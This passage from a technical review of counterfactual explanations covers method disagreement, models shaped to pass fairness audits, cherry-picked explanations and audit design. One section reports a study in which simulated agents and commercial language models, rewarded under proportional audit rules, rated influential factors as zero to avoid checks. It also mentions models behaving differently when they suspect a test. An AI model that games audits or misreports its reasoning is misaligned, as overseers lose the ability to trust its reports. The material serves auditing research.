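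The 99.6% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a feature counts as avoidable if at least one method leaves it unchanged, and one short explanation already leaves out most features. The version of NICE built for sparsity changed about 15% of the features, so it left out about 85% on its own. The other nine methods make it possible to avoid nearly all of the rest, including those that the shortest explanation relies on. Long explanations also push up the other figure. The version of NICE that returns a real case with the other outcome changed about 44% of the features by itself.

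Methods can disagree more on an individual case than they do on average. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applies ten methods to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and every feature appears in at least one explanation.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement comes from the criterion, as in the age and income case. Most methods use several criteria at once, either adding them into one score or ranking them by priority. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that developers usually defend their choice of criteria but rarely defend how they combine them. The way they combine them still affects which features the applicant hears about.

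Two search methods with the same goal can also return different counterfactuals, because finding the best one for a complex model is hard. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), existing methods usually find a valid counterfactual but can't guarantee that it is the best.

The results from Brughmans and colleagues allow a rough comparison of these two sources, because the versions of NICE search in similar ways but optimize for different things. One measure of disagreement between two explanations is the share of features that only one changes, out of all the features that at least one changes. For the random forests, this share was 19% between the versions built for sparsity and for closeness, and 41% between the versions built for sparsity and for realism. It was 67% between the sparsity version and SEDC, which also aims at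 short explanations but searches differently. The figures for the neural networks were similar.

So changing the search made more difference here than changing the criterion. Length confounds this comparison, because SEDC's explanations were more than twice as long and explanations of different lengths cannot fully overlap. Two methods that return real cases from the training data differed by only 7%, but Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals.

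Many searches also involve chance. Hinns and colleagues studied a version of DiCE that copies randomly chosen values from other people's records into the applicant's. It changes one feature at first, then more, and returns the first result that flips the decision. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, can change the result. The researchers tried 50 seeds for this search and 50 for training the model, a random forest on the Adult data, and compared the average number of features changed across the same 500 people.

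Changing the model's seed made less difference than changing the search's seed. In a separate comparison of closeness and realism, switching to another DiCE method made more difference than changing seeds. Averages over 500 people probably understate how much an individual's explanation varies, since differences in opposite directions cancel out. These averages also measure the quality of the explanations, not which features appear in them. Two runs could have the same average sparsity even if one often changed race and the other never did.

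The last source is the choice among equally accurate models. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who would need £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another. Brughmans and colleagues found that the type of model had little influence on disagreement, but this does not show that the choice of model is unimportant. They compared how much the ten methods disagreed about the forest with how much they disagreed about the network, and the two amounts could be equal even if the models required completely different changes.

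Disagreement between models also differs from the other kinds because an overseer can resolve it by running the model in use. If the lender uses the model that requires £15,000, running it will show that the £5,000 counterfactual is false of that model. An overseer can't use this test to choose between the raise with 10 extra years and turning 70, because both flip the same model's decision.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

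Two valid counterfactuals for the same decision can differ without contradicting each other, because each names a change that would have been enough to alter the decision, and there can be more than one such change. They would contradict each other only if one person said that the model approves a particular edited application and another said that it rejects the same one. Brughmans and colleagues argue that disagreement between counterfactuals does not make any of them wrong.

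A decision can have several valid counterfactuals, so it is a mistake to read one of them as the reason for the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a small logical example that we can turn into a loan decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has both a job and savings. An applicant has a job but no savings and no guarantor, so the lender rejects him. It is true that he would have been approved with savings, and also true that he would have been approved with a guarantor.

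But "he was rejected because he had no savings" is at best incomplete, since the lender approves people without savings if they have a guarantor. Lacking both guarantees his rejection. Ignatiev and colleagues combine the two counterfactuals into a single statement, that the lender would have approved him if he had savings or a guarantor.

A set of facts is a sufficient reason for a decision if those facts guarantee it whatever the other features are. A minimal change is a set of features that can flip the decision when no smaller part of the set can. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every minimal change. If a reason shared no feature with some minimal change, someone could make that change and flip the decision while leaving every fact in the reason as it was, so those facts would not guarantee the decision. An overseer who knows only one minimal change therefore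 knows that the reason includes at least one of its features, but may not know the rest of the reason.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. Suppose a different lender rejects anyone who has defaulted on a loan and anyone without a job. If an applicant has both problems, removing only the default or adding only a job doesn't change the decision. An auditor who tried each edit separately might conclude that neither factor matters, although each was enough for a rejection. The same could happen with an AI agent that has two motives for one action.

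This logic depends only on which features change, not on how much they change. It would rule out earning €40,000 more and being 10 years older, because age alone can flip the decision, even though that takes an increase of 45 years.

Disagreement is a fault when the provider claims that its counterfactuals are more than valid. Suppose two runs each report "the smallest change" under the same distance measure, but one change is larger than the other. The larger change would still flip the decision, but that search failed to find the smallest one. An overseer should therefore check what the provider claims.

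Disagreement among counterfactuals can also cause harm when every one of them is true. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that there is no principled way to choose among counterfactuals, which gives the provider a lot of discretion when its interests conflict with the applicant's. Providers can exploit that discretion to hide a sensitive feature. More accurate counterfactuals would not solve this problem, because it comes from who chooses among them.

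### What the remedies cost

Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that showing people several diverse counterfactuals might often help them more than showing only the closest one. Laugel and colleagues support this because developers rarely know what a particular user needs. Seeing several counterfactuals also makes it harder to mistake one change for the whole reason for the decision.

Laugel and colleagues found many definitions of diversity for sets of counterfactuals, some of them conflicting. In the age and income case, earning €65,000 at 35 is far from earning €80,000 at 60, but both options change the same two features. An overseer would learn more from a set whose counterfactuals change different features.

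Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) warn in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* that a long list of counterfactuals is likely to overwhelm people unless someone filters it. They add that acting on one counterfactual may rule out another, since an applicant who takes a full-time job to qualify for a loan may have to give up the degree that would also have worked. Showing every counterfactual would avoid having to choose among them, but Brughmans and colleagues note that it could reveal a company's model to competitors.

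Listing every counterfactual for a decision may not be possible. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of counterfactuals may grow exponentially with the number of features. If changing any five of 20 features reversed a decision, there would be 15,504 equally sparse explanations. A set of five or ten would omit nearly all of them, so an overseer could infer very little from a feature's absence from the set.

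One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, earning €65,000 at 35 dominates earning €80,000 at 60, because both change two features and the first changes each by less. Removing dominated counterfactuals shortens the list without anyone having to decide how many euros of income count as much as one year of age.

The reader still has to choose from the remaining options, and adding criteria usually makes the list longer. For example, the option at 60 might return if realism also counted. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) selects a single explanation from those produced by nine methods. Stefanowski reports that the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best individual methods. This saves the reader effort, but picking one option by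 rule again requires deciding how the criteria trade off.

Removing dominated options can be dangerous for an overseer. Suppose that changing only an applicant's race would flip a decision, and so would a small raise. Both change one feature, but the raise is likely to count as the smaller change. If it does, it dominates the change of race, and the filter removes the most important finding, which is that the decision depends on race.

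A provider could commit in advance to an order of preference among features, which *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* says can produce a unique explanation. This reduces the provider's discretion over individual cases. But if the order places income before race, race will never appear in the explanation when a change in income would also change the decision, so whoever sets the order still has a lot of power.

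In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) try to give the choice a more rigorous basis. They list nine axioms for explanation methods and prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations of them. In one example, a model chooses an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the cinema if the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading.

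Suppose we want a fact about this case that would change the decision if it were replaced with any other value. The weather doesn't qualify, because the model also picks the cinema in mild weather. Her hobby doesn't qualify, because the model picks the cinema for climbers in freezing weather. Changing both doesn't always change the decision either. A method that requires this guarantee must therefore return nothing here, even though an ordinary counterfactual exists (in hot weather the model would have picked the beach). Someone has to choose between giving up the guarantee and leaving some people without an explanation.

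The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce just one of them. The axioms clarify what a method guarantees, but they may not determine which counterfactual to report. Both the raise with 10 extra years and turning 70 meet the most basic requirement, ordinary validity.

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a more modest improvement, stating what must stay the same for each change to work. In the guarantor example, getting savings works as long as the applicant keeps his job, while getting a guarantor works whatever happens to his job and savings. This tells the reader more about the model than the two changes alone would, without listing every possible change. Computing these conditions requires software that can prove how the model behaves over a range of inputs. The researchers demonstrated this on tree ensembles and neural networks.

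**Requiring the counterfactual to work across models.** Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the closest counterfactual that every model in a set of nearly equally accurate models would accept. For a linear model, the condition is

$$\hat\theta\cdot x'-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}\ \ge\ t$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of weights of the best-fitting model, $x'$ is the counterfactual, and $t$ is the score needed for approval. $\varepsilon$ is how much worse another model may fit and still belong to the set, and the matrix $H$ measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is the most the score can fall when another model in the set replaces the best-fitting one.

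The lender from the previous section approves applicants when 2 × income + savings reaches 3. Suppose the set contains every model whose two weights are within a distance of 0.2 of (2, 1). The closest counterfactual, (1.2, 0.6), scores exactly 3 with the original weights but only 2.73 with the least favourable weights in the set. To be approved by every model in the set, the applicant needs about (1.32, 0.66), a change about 10% larger than the original one.

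Turbal and colleagues prove that the distance from the original input always rises as the set of models a counterfactual must work for grows. In one test with neural networks on diabetes data, 98% of their counterfactuals worked for every model in a group with slightly altered weights, compared with 31% for ROAR, an older method. Their counterfactuals were also farther from the original on average, at 3.22 compared with 1.86 for ROAR.

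They also prove that the linear version has only one solution, which they present as an answer to the problem of multiple explanations. But the solution is unique only after someone chooses the distance measure, the size of the set and the features that may change. On a German credit dataset, one of their counterfactuals changed the applicant's age. When the researchers ruled that out and asked for fewer changes, the method reduced the loan's size and length instead.

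Kinjo returns several options instead of one. No other option beats any of them across all the models, and the user again has to pick one. Either approach makes sense for an applicant who may reapply after the lender has updated its model. But an overseer usually wants to know about the model in use, and a counterfactual designed to work for many models may hide what is peculiar to that one.

An overseer with access to the model can avoid much of this disagreement by asking narrower questions than which explanation is best. They can ask for the smallest change in age alone that flips the decision, then do the same for income, and then for the two together. The answers won't conflict, because each is about a different set of features.

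## Manipulated models and selectively reported counterfactuals

When an auditor sees only harmless counterfactuals, the model may be fair, its owner may have shaped it so that the auditor's search finds nothing wrong, or the provider of the counterfactuals may have found a damaging one and reported another. Rerunning the search does not help against a manipulated model, because it returns the same misleading result. Rerunning the search can expose selective reporting, but only if the auditor knows exactly which search to run.

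### Models shaped to pass an audit

Auditors can test a model's fairness by comparing the average size of the change that rejected people in different groups would need to be accepted. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can defeat this test. Under the paper's manipulated models, the groups appeared to need similar changes, but slightly altering the input made the change needed by one group 1.8 to 20 times smaller.

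The searches they tested are vulnerable because they start from the original input and can get stuck far from the closest counterfactual. An obvious defence is to start somewhere else. The table shows how well this worked for the 2017 method on Communities and Crime, a dataset used to predict violent crime in US communities from 99 features. An unmodified model was 81.2% accurate.

| Where the search starts | Cost reduction after the slight change | Model's accuracy |
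|---|---|---|
| The original input | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| The average of cases with a favourable prediction | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| A random point | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| The original input plus random noise | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Adding noise to the search's starting point nearly removed the effect, but accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. The noise does not change the model's predictions, so it should not make an honest provider's model less accurate. The lower accuracy must belong to a model that its owner had adapted to the noisy search.

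The drawback was also smaller in other tests. With two other search methods on the same data, noise left no real advantage (1.04 and 0.82 times) and accuracy stayed at about 80%. On a German credit dataset, noise left reductions of 1.3 to 1.4 times. Reductions of that size are not suspicious in themselves, because when Slack and colleagues made the same slight changes to inputs of unmodified models, the largest reduction in eight comparisons was about 1.5 times.

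The researchers also let the search change fewer features, removing ten at a time until 59 of the 99 were left. This made the manipulation less effective with little loss of accuracy. But an auditor learns nothing about a feature that the search cannot change, so sensitive features would have to stay among those it can change.

Smaller models were also harder to manipulate. Cutting the parameters to a quarter substantially reduced the effect of the manipulation, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. An auditor would have to require small models from everyone, so honest providers would lose accuracy too.

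Checking whether the counterfactuals were realistic did not reveal that the models had been manipulated. The check measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real case with a favourable outcome, then compared it with the distance from that real case to its own nearest neighbour. The counterfactuals that appeared close to the input after the slight change looked the most realistic. One of the four search methods already favoured realistic counterfactuals, but even with that method the slight change cut the distance from input to counterfactual by more than half.

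Realism can make an honest model's counterfactuals steadier, but it does not show whether a model is honest. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) added noise to the inputs of ordinary models and measured how far the counterfactuals moved. Realistic counterfactuals moved less than the closest ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference ranged from large (a median distance of 2.4 against 9.3 for a decision tree on wine data) to small (23.1 against 24.1 for a decision tree on breast cancer data).

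Artelt and colleagues also proved a result that could mislead an auditor. If a linear model has $d$ features and we add independent noise with variance 1 to each, the expected squared distance between the old and new closest counterfactuals is

$$d-1$$

With $d = 99$ features, the counterfactual moves an expected squared distance of 98. This is not a sign of severe instability, because the noise added to the input has an expected squared length of 99, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input did. Since the counterfactual will move even in a harmless model, an auditor looking for manipulation should compare the cost of recourse before and after a slight change to the input.

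Slack and colleagues assumed that the owner knows which search the auditor will use, which they thought reasonable because agencies often publish their tests. They left open whether a model built to fool one search would also fool another. An auditor could exploit the assumption by publishing the standard that a model has to meet but keeping some of the searches private.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the options

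A provider can mislead an auditor without modifying its model by choosing which counterfactuals to report, because many may be valid for the same decision. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. A lender's model rejects her, and the provider finds five changes that would get her approved.

| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Straight-line distance |
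|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The provider's rule is to report the sparsest counterfactual. That is option 1, which changes her gender. To avoid revealing this, the provider announces that it ranks counterfactuals by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Option 3 now comes first, at 1.025 against 1.044, and does not change her gender. The provider tells her that she needed €1,000 more, a permanent job and one more year of age. All of this is true of the model, and distance is a reasonable criterion.

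Option 3's ranking as the closest is also fragile, because the distances are scaled by the range of values among the applicant and the five options. Suppose the provider had also found a sixth valid option, with an income of €45,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. The provider would never report it, since option 3 achieves the same with a smaller raise. But it would double the range of incomes, and option 1 would become the closest again, at 1.011 against 1.021. A provider could therefore change which option is closest by adding or dropping one that nobody would choose.

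Hinns and colleagues use this kind of case to define cherry-picking. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models the provider considers and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of search methods, with each random seed counted separately. For an input $x$, the available counterfactuals are

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\;:\;f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is what method $A$ returns for model $f$. The provider ranks these by some rule, which must also settle ties. A reported counterfactual is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. Option 3 is cherry-picked because the provider's real rule was sparsity. The auditor sees only the stated rule, under which option 3 does rank first. The researchers call this kind of concealment "omittance". It also covers leaving out models, methods or seeds that the provider tried.

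The definition doesn't depend on motive, so even a provider who reports the second-best option by mistake counts as cherry-picking. It also assumes the rule is sound, although a rule fixed in advance can still keep gender out of every explanation.

### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with full access has the model, code, seeds and stated rule, and can rerun everything. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult income data. Their hypothetical provider ran a random search with ten seeds for each person, and secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could find people for whom another seed gave a closer one than the provider had reported.

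When the provider claimed to report the sparsest counterfactual, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases, but a sparser one existed in 8 of the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of 10 would miss every discrepancy about 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so the provider could often avoid reporting changes to sensitive features without choosing a less sparse counterfactual. The comparison missed this because it counted a discrepancy only when the reported counterfactual changed more features than necessary. If the provider had committed to a tie-breaking rule, the auditor could also have caught it choosing the wrong counterfactual among equally sparse ones.

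Even a perfect match does not prove that the provider was honest. Suppose a random search changes an applicant's gender in half of its runs. The provider will need two attempts on average to get a counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged, and can then disclose the seed that produced it. The auditor will reproduce the result exactly, without learning about any discarded runs.

An auditor with only partial access, who lacks the seeds or the model itself, for example, has to judge whether the reported counterfactuals look worse than an honest search would produce. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run gave sparser counterfactuals on average. The search stops at the first flip, so ruling out some features can lead it to a shorter counterfactual by chance,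 and a provider who hides gender may even appear to give better explanations.

An auditor who can run the search would probably learn more from counting how often sensitive features appear than from checking quality scores. If unmanipulated runs changed gender for 5% of people, the chance of seeing no such change among 100 people would be about 0.6%. A provider could evade this check by reporting a few changes in gender where they do little harm. It could also declare that it leaves out features applicants cannot change, though that would at least tell the auditor what is missing.

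An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Applicants or journalists might be in this position if they pooled the explanations a lender had sent out but had no access to its model or methods. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the auditor cannot rule out any model, search method or ranking rule, they cannot show that any reported counterfactual was cherry-picked.

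There is an exception when the provider claims to use a simple model. Suppose a lender says its model is linear, so that more income always pushes the score in the same direction. One applicant learns that earning more would have got her the loan, and another learns that earning less would have got him one. No linear model could produce both explanations, so the lender's description must be wrong. The researchers note that banks have often used simple scoring models, but the law does not generally require them to.

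One better counterfactual is enough to prove that a provider cherry-picked the one it reported, but proving that it didn't may require checking every possible alternative.

### When the audit depends on the report

Auditors with limited time may check only the factors that a provider or a model describes as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can backfire. The researchers asked language models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. To check a rating, they replaced or removed that part of the input several times and measured how often the answer changed.

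The penalty for a wrong rating was the squared difference between the rating $p$ and the measured share. If the true share is $\Delta$ and the auditor tests $n$ altered copies, the expected penalty for a factor that gets checked is

$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first part disappears if the rating is truthful. The second comes from measuring the share with few copies, and it remains whatever the rating is. If a factor changes the answer half the time and each check uses three copies, a truthful rating of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083 when the auditor checks it, and a rating of 0 receives 0.333. A truthful rating is therefore better if every factor is equally likely to be checked. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a factor rated 0 is never checked and receives no penalty, so hiding it is better than rating it truthfully.

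Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the ratings with the best expected score. When factors were checked in proportion to their ratings, the agent gave a zero to 36.9% of all factors even though they had influenced the answer. The other ratings counted as truthful, but many were correct zeros for factors with no influence, so the agent hid more than 36.9% of the factors that mattered. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that was checked made the agent exaggerate irrelevant factors instead.

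When the chance of a check did not depend on the ratings, all of the agent's ratings were truthful. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings was enough to make about 98% of the ratings truthful. This requires no extra checks, since it only redirects existing ones. Two other scoring rules gave similar results.

The researchers also tested five commercial language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They told each model to maximise its reward, explained the audit rule and gave it a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide everything under proportional checks and to tell the truth under independent ones, which shows little more than that they can pick the largest number. When the prompt described the rule but not the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less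 often. In games with repeated feedback, proportional checks led to somewhat more hiding.

So there is only weak evidence that current models work out this strategy for themselves, but their ratings can be wrong even without such an incentive. In one example, Helen did badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and rated the candidates' identities 0, yet its answer changed when the researchers altered the identities. If factors were checked in proportion to their ratings, nobody would have tested this one.

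The researchers treat this as a hidden dependence on gender, but the edit may not support that. Their method for these questions swaps identity details between the two people. If the swap made John the one who did badly, an unprejudiced model would also change its answer. The rating of 0 would still be wrong, because the answer depends on who did what, but the change would not be evidence of a stereotype.

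A lender has a similar incentive if a regulator mainly checks the features the lender admits to using, because leaving gender out of the explanations would also keep it out of the audit. Some checks should therefore cover sensitive features regardless of what the lender reports.

### What to settle before the audit

Hinns and colleagues conclude that preventing cherry-picking is more promising than detecting it afterwards, and recommend that regulators agree on standard procedures for each sector. These procedures should leave the provider as few choices as possible once it has seen the counterfactuals.

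The provider should commit to a criterion such as "sparsity" or "proximity", along with the scale for each feature and the data used to set that scale. In the loan example, the winning counterfactual depended on how the provider scaled income and age. The commitment should also list the models, the search methods and the features that may change.

Counterfactuals often tie when they are ranked by the number of features changed, and each tie leaves the provider free to choose which one to report. An auditor could require a tie-breaking rule that favours disclosure. For example, the provider would have to report any counterfactual that changes a sensitive feature and ties for first place.

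**Seeds and computing effort.** Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring a set of seeds in advance or combining results from several. It would be safer still for the auditor to choose the seeds after the provider has handed over the model and code, since the provider could otherwise try many sets and declare the most convenient. The parties should also fix the length of the search in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time.

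**Direct queries.** An auditor who can submit applications to the model doesn't have to rely on the provider's counterfactuals. In the loan example, the auditor could submit applications from two 30-year-olds, a woman and a man, each with an income of €28,000 and a temporary job. If the model approves only the man, its decision depends on gender, whichever of the five options the provider reported. This test also avoids the search that a manipulated model exploits.

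Direct queries work only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches itself and deleted what they found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. (Language models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, as a later section discusses.)

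A provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the correct answers to five of the applications, the chance that those five include a changed one is only about 2.5%. Pairs of applications that differ in a single field may be even easier to fake, because the provider can easily recognise them and see exactly what the auditor is testing.

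Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test in a larger set. The provider commits to answers for the whole set, and the auditor then uses a cryptographic technique to look up some of them without revealing which. A provider who wants to be confident of passing has to falsify many more answers. In simulated audits on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the provider, but the chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the cases, even with 50 known answers. These estimates assume that the provider changes enough answers to be reasonably sure of passing under a cautious formula. A provider who took more risk could change fewer and would be harder to catch.

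The auditor's known answers have to stay secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that a provider who knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always appear both fair and honest. Secrecy is not a complete solution, though. They also simulated audits that used private labelled data to spot implausible answers. Even with 5,000 queries, the largest audit size, the provider could still hide some unfairness in three of the four settings they show. The exception was recognising whether someone in a photo is smiling, an easy task on which accurate models rarely make mistakes, so false answers stand out.

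A provider can also change its model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) derives limits on what a one-time audit can prevent, and finds that every untested case leaves some room for later manipulation. Larger audits bring diminishing returns. Auditors may therefore do better to save part of their budget for later queries, sent at unannounced times through the same channel that customers use.

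## Writing counterfactual edits for text

Text has no separate columns for an auditor to change one at a time. It is also hard to say how large an edit is. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check prescriptions, and a patient's notes contain the first sentence in this table.

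| Version | Sentence | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The patient is not allergic to penicillin. | 0 | – |
| One-word edit | The patient is allergic to penicillin. | 1 | Reversed |
| Paraphrase | Penicillin does not cause an allergic reaction in this patient. | 9 | Unchanged |

A good model should object to penicillin after the one-word edit and keep its original answer after the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase is nine times as far from the original. Some researchers compare meaning instead, by having another model turn each text into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the two lists match. The result depends on what that model learned to treat as similar.

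The right edit also depends on which other answer the overseer has in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the question of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" changes the answer to the bed, while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to the laundry hamper.

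### People and trained editors

At first, people edited examples from existing datasets by hand, as *AutoCAD* (2022) describes in the work of Kaushik and colleagues (2019) and Gardner and colleagues (2020). Researchers call the edited examples counterfactually augmented data when they add them to training data, and contrast sets when they use them to test a model. Writing them is slow and expensive. People also tend to make the same few kinds of edit, which can teach a model new misleading patterns.

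These edits change the correct answer, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. A valid counterfactual has to change the model's answer, which may stay the same even when the correct answer changes. If someone reverses a positive review's verdict and the model still calls it positive, the edit has failed as a counterfactual but exposed a mistake by the model.

Ross and colleagues automated the writing of these edits with a method called MiCE. It uses the classifier under study and a second language model that fills in blanks. The classifier's gradients show which words most affected its prediction. During training, MiCE blanks out between 20% and 55% of the words, starting with the most influential, and the second model learns to restore them when given the text's label. After training, MiCE supplies the opposite label, so the second model fills the blanks with words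 that suit that label. MiCE tries different amounts of blanking, with 15 fillings for each, and stops when the classifier's answer flips.

MiCE flipped the model's prediction for every film review in the test, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% of multiple-choice reading questions. The edits changed 17%, 26% and 33% of the words respectively. Blanking out random words instead of influential ones required larger edits (26%, 38% and 44%). The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, measured by how predictable they were to another language model.

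These edits are small relative to the text, but 17% of a 230-word review is about 40 words, which is too many to isolate a single factor. Short edits can also change more than one factor. In one of the reading questions, the writer of a letter promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model answers that she will travel by train. MiCE replaced the station with "your home on foot", and the answer changed to "on foot". But it also added the word "house" to the next sentence, and an overseer would have to undo that change to find out whether it mattered.

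Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues released in 2021, generates edits without using the model under study. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on existing pairs of original and edited sentences. Users can request a particular type of edit, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight, including negation, deletion and changing a quantifier such as "all" or "some". According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the researchers then ran the edits through a model and kept those that changed its prediction the most. People could not predict how the model would respond to these edits, so the method seems good at finding surprising behaviour, though only behaviour that Polyjuice's edits trigger.

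### General language models as editors

Researchers can now ask a general-purpose language model to write the edit, but a single request often fails to flip a classifier's label. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives the language model feedback after each failed edit and has it revise the text. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own critique of its edit. The process stops at the first flip, because further revisions can undo it.

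On average, this method flipped many more answers than the three methods it was compared with, and similarity to the original fell by only about 5%. Similarity could fall much further on particular tasks. When Qwen3-32B edited news articles to change their topic label, a single request worked 16% of the time and repeated attempts with written critiques worked 73%, but the similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts, fell from 0.86 to 0.54. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, success rose from 52% to 75% and similarity hardly changed.

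An overseer who wants to test a particular factor can instead ask a language model to change that factor and leave everything else alone. The edit may be confounded, meaning that it changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem with reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They found that when GPT-4o rewrote texts, it corrected typing errors even when told to change nothing else.

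One test added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel. The errors should lower the reward model's score, but the first letter should have no effect, so the correct answer was known in advance. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

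Their solution is to have the model rewrite the text a second time, to restore the original factor. The review again started with "It", but the spelling remained correct, and the score stayed at −5.6. Write $R$ for the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of text $y$ that gives the factor the value $w$, where 1 means the factor is present and 0 means it is absent. For a text that has the factor, the estimated effect is

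$$\delta=R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

For this review, the effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Reber and colleagues average this effect over many texts. As they added errors to more words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

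The errors cancel only if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and simply add to or subtract from the score. Spelling corrections meet these conditions well, but other changes may not. Rewriting a response to be more helpful may lengthen it, and rewriting it to be less helpful may shorten it, so the two rewrites would still differ in length. The method can still correct some misleading results. On several leading reward models, comparing ordinary long and short responses gave a much higher estimate of how much length raises the score than comparing double rewrites did.

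In 2024 an alignment researcher proposed having a language model search for counterfactual inputs that expose flaws people overlook, such as a small change to a paper's code that undermines its main claim. The proposal included a rough test of its similarity measure on a passage rewritten in another author's style, but it did not show that the search could find a hidden flaw.

### Explaining outputs that vary

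In the examples so far, the model chose a label or gave a score. A chatbot writes a whole text, and may write a different one each time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for the parts of a prompt that make the outputs toxic, for example, or politically slanted. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the prompt several times and have a classifier score each output.
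2. Combine the scores into one number, such as the share of toxic outputs, and continue only if it exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Replace one word of the prompt at a time with underscores, rerun each version equally often, and report every word whose removal brings the number below the threshold.
4. Test combinations of the remaining words, shortest first, and stop after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

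The threshold determines what the explanation means. In the first example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and its stories had a negative tone on average. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, so the word explains the negative average. But GPT-2 still wrote plenty of negative stories. If the user had wanted almost none, removing "horrible" would not have been enough.

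The three case studies used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. In the first study, the models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier judged whether each article leaned right. A word counted as an explanation if masking it reduced the number of right-leaning articles below 5 out of 10.

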